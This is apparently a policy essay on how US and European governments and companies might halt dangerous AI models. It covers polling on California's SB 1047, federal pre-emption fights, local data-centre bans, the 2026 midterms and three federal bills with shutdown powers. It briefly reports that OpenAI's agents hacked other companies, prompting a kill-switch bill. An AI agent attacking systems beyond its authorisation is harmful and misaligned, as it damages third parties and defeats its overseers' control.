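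This route has clearer consent, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the law with such models in mind. The procedure is also better, at least on paper. But it might be slower, and a model withdrawn only in Europe would still be available to hackers elsewhere. A statute gives a company and its customers a basis for challenging the regulator when they think it is wrong, though it doesn't guarantee good judgement about which models are dangerous.

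A developer can also withdraw a model without government involvement. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested online. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warmer manner and described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

OpenAI did not legally need anyone's permission to withdraw GPT-4o, and it did not have to hear its users' objections. It restored the model because it feared losing those users. That kind of pressure works on a company but hardly at all on a government department. It is also unreliable, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests.

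The protesters show who might resist a real halt, though they weren't a sample of the public and weren't objecting to a safety measure. Fable 5 had been out for three days when it was withdrawn, too short a time for many people to depend on it, whereas GPT-4o had been available for more than a year. People will therefore probably oppose withdrawing a familiar model far more than stopping a new one before release, even if both pose the same risk.

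## From opinion to law: state rules, data centres and the 2026 elections

Most Americans want safety rules for AI even if the rules slow its development. By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law that set safety standards for powerful AI or gave the government a procedure for stopping a dangerous model. States had written most of the binding rules, and much of the argument in Congress was about whether to let them do so.

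### Three polls on one Californian bill

California came close to enacting a limited halt in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Supporters and opponents of the bill both had polls to cite. AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024) found a large majority in favour. A month later, a poll by the firm Bold Decision, reported in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), found more opposition than support. According to The American Prospect, the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting a poll with that result just before the final votes. The institute then wrote a third poll with Dean Ball, a policy writer who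 was sceptical of regulating AI and later objected to the Statement on Superintelligence. It published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| | Institute, July | Bold Decision, August | Institute and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests, and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken precautions | Create a state agency, and fine small startups that don't implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Require safety protocols and audits, create a state board, and let the attorney general sue |
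| Case for it | Criminals could use AI for cyberattacks | None | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against it | Red tape that drives companies away | Companies leave, taking investment and jobs | Power concentrates in a few companies, and open-source AI suffers |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

Support for the bill went from a 39-point lead in July polling to an 18-point deficit in August, but public opinion hadn't moved that far in a month. Bold Decision gave respondents no argument for the bill and, just before asking about it, told them that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs in five years. The poll's mention of startups was also misleading, because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Rosenblatt's memo omits who paid for the poll, which AAPOR's rules require pollsters to disclose.

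The September result is the most trustworthy of the three because a critic of the bill helped to write the question, but it doesn't show that support was firm. When the same voters heard more arguments, they sided with the bill's supporters by 54% to 28%. When they heard who was on each side, including Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the lead shrank to 48% to 33%. The questions differ, so comparing the results doesn't measure persuasion precisely, but it suggests that prominent opponents could have narrowed the gap in a long campaign.

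In a 2024 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto California's AI safety bill, calling its requirements premature and saying they would duplicate federal efforts. The bill had passed easily, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024). He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

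A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and its bar on releasing dangerous models. New York passed a similar law, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill.

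California may consider a halt again. On 7 December 2026, state lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and mandatory plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### The fight over barring states

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. AI companies generally want it, because one national rulebook is easier to follow than fifty. Congress has considered it repeatedly:

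| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Bar most state AI regulation for ten years, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Add pre-emption to the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act: federal transparency and audit rules, and three years of pre-emption | The sponsors turned its core into the FRONTIER Act in July |
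| September 2026 | Senate draft: power to block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws | No law by December |

Few likely voters want to bar states from regulating AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked them which arrangement came closest to their view. Only 16% chose barring states, while 50% would let states regulate until Congress passed a law and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Even among Republicans, only 20% chose to bar states.

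The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. But half of all voters chose an option under which state authority lasts only until Congress acts. Together with the 16%, that makes 66% who might accept a single set of federal rules once Congress passed one. The June and September 2026 proposals both offered federal rules in exchange for pre-emption, so the 16% is a poor measure of their popularity.

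Other polls are similarly ambiguous. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which 57% opposed adding pre-emption to the defence bill and 19% supported it. Some of the 57% may have objected mainly to putting AI policy in a military spending bill. In early 2026, 52% told Annenberg that the federal government, rather than the states, should take the lead on regulating AI.

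Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 wanted AI developed carefully, but 28% chose the technology industry to oversee it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). About a tenth wanted no regulation. A legislator could therefore count on support for caution, but not for any particular regulator.

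The split arises partly because people had to choose one answer. In May 2026, Fox News asked voters how much responsibility each body should have. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% wanted the industry to have a great deal of responsibility, 51% wanted this for the federal government and 39% for state governments. Many voters evidently want several bodies involved, which is easier to write into law than the December result suggests.

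### Why the bargain kept failing

Pre-emption made a federal law harder to pass because each side wanted something the other refused to give up. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her, according to LawAI (2026).

Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have applied the leading states' transparency, audit and whistleblower rules nationwide, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in return, states would have lost some of their power to regulate AI for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours stronger safety rules, ran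 advertisements against pre-emption in Trahan's home state. Chip Roy, a staunchly conservative Republican, also objected, calling pre-emption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards that left states free to go further. The draft that Senate negotiators were offering, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), included a power to block models and a legal duty of care for AI companies, but would also override state laws.

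Most bills never got a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The off switch is a good test of how much public support helps a proposal become law, since 86% of voters wanted one in June. After OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for voting on it, Josh Hawley's safety bill or the proposed ban on superintelligence.

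The White House also intervened in Utah, where Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't end his career in a Republican state, though one race isn't enough evidence that the issue won him votes.

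### Data centres, where neighbours can stop something

Members of the public can do little to stop a company from training a model, but they have more influence over data centres, which need land, electricity and often a local council's permission. Residents can attend the meeting where the council decides and vote out the councillors.

Two national surveys in early 2026 produced rather different figures for opposition:

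| | Quinnipiac University | Annenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 19–23 March | 17 February–20 March |
| Question | An AI data centre in your community | New data centres in your area |
| Support | 24% | 21% |
| Oppose | 65% | 49% |
| Neither | 11% didn't know or didn't answer | 30% neutral |

The main reason is probably that Annenberg offered a neutral answer and Quinnipiac University didn't. Among people who took a side, the share opposed was nearly the same:

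$$\frac{65}{65 + 24} \approx 73\% \qquad\qquad \frac{49}{49 + 21} = 70\%$$

Quinnipiac's question mentioned AI, which may also have drawn more opposition. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, while Annenberg surveyed most of its respondents online. The 49% is the better estimate of how many people would object without being pushed to choose. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) puts strong opposition at 31%, and those people are the most likely to attend a meeting.

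In the Quinnipiac poll, 78% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. When opponents were offered three reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the reasons concerned AI itself, so the poll doesn't measure how many people oppose data centres as a way of slowing AI. Some do seem to have AI in mind, because offering guardrails on AI reduced support for a local ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

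In August 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres after residents objected to a large project. In July 2026, a video accompanying Baeza Garcia's article discussed a one-year ban on AI construction by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. Both measures halt construction rather than AI development.

A company that can't build a data centre in one town can try another. After Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, the developer continued with a redesigned project outside the city's control. Local bans could slow powerful AI only if enough places adopted them to make computing power scarce or expensive. Even then, they would slow careful AI companies as much as reckless ones, and they wouldn't affect models that already exist.

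### What the midterms showed

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. It can be low even when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 80% of voters want limits on AI, but only 1 in 50 of them would change their vote over the issue. Another 8% oppose limits, and 1 in 4 of them would change theirs. A candidate who backs limits would gain 1.6% of the electorate (0.80 × 0.02) and lose 2% (0.08 × 0.25), a net loss despite majority support for limits.

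Polls rarely measure how important AI is to voters compared with other issues. In the Fox News survey of May 2026, 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but respondents didn't have to rank AI against prices or health care. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is a forecast rather than a measure of its current importance. The institute conceded in 2024 that AI was less salient than other topics.

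Some voters also saw little difference between the parties on AI. In early 2026 Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump. AI regulation had the most "about the same" answers, at 24%. It also had the smallest partisan gap of the eight, though the gap was still very large, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thinking Harris would have done better. People who see no difference between the candidates on AI can't use their vote to change AI policy.

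Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a review by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates from both parties campaigned on. They talked about job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are the public's more immediate worries, and a candidate elected on them has no particular mandate to halt powerful AI.

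AI became a more salient issue, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, judged that it didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The same analysis found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a pro-safety group, received $20 million from Anthropic. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies with different views of regulation.

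A group's record of wins and losses is weak evidence of its influence. Groups often back candidates who would have won anyway, and a large swing to the Democrats improves the record of whichever group backed more of them. Still, candidates respond to the threat of an expensive campaign against them, and the results should make them less afraid of the industry's money.

### What three federal bills would let the government halt

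Within a month of the election, members of Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The bills differ mainly in what the government could stop and when:

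| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| What the government could halt | A dangerous model | The release of any advanced model until it gives approval | A dangerous model, by emergency order if necessary, and growth in capabilities beyond a set rate |
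| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

FRONTIER is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which had sponsors from both parties and was meant to avoid differing state rules. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

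MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would bar companies from releasing a model until the regulator approved it, whereas FRONTIER would presumably let them release it unless the government acted. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could also make that approach more open.

SAFE AI is the only one that directly addresses the pace of development. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which together with those limits could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This is an enforceable slowdown, close to what 47% chose in Quinnipiac's September poll. Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, it wouldn't permanently outlaw superintelligence.

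Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the final text includes the due process that the sponsors promise, a future withdrawal could have a much clearer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic.

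Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the 6 to 12 months that Amodei warned about in September 2026 had passed.

None of the proposals had become law by early December, and their sponsors, including Sanders and Casar, may have to start again in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The administration continues to act on its own. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

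### Did 2026 change who decides?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. An AI company can lose billions of dollars from a single rule and employs people to follow every draft. A voter who would like more safety testing has little reason to read the drafts. On this view, organised interests decide the details of AI policy when public opinion is broad but weakly held.

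Newsom vetoed a bill that most Californians supported, and Congress hasn't voted on an off switch that hardly anyone opposes. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which few voters would otherwise have known about. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

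Anthropic then said it would revise the bill after a backlash from AI safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This only partly supports the opposite view, because the advocates are an organised interest too. The companies are no longer the only ones influencing legislation, but that isn't quite the same as the public taking charge.

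The failure of pre-emption is stronger evidence against Olson's view. Much of the industry wanted it, it came up several times in 18 months, and by December the leading bills had dropped it. State officials and campaign groups did much to defeat it, but they could point to polls in which few voters in either party wanted to bar states from regulating AI. It seems easier for the public to block an unpopular law than to get a popular one passed, because Congress has many ways to stop a bill and opponents need only one.

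The bills became stronger in 2026 more because of events than public opinion, since most Americans already wanted limits in 2023. Mythos motivated Trahan, and OpenAI's hacking incident led directly to a kill-switch bill. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had to heed the warnings from experts and industry executives. Broad public support probably made it safer for politicians to respond to such events, but it hadn't been enough to make them act beforehand.

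The next Congress will be a better test. If it passes binding standards over the industry's objections and leaves state laws alone, it will be hard to argue that weakly held opinion has little influence. A law that mostly requires companies to publish their own safety plans, and bars states from requiring more, would fit Olson's account much better.
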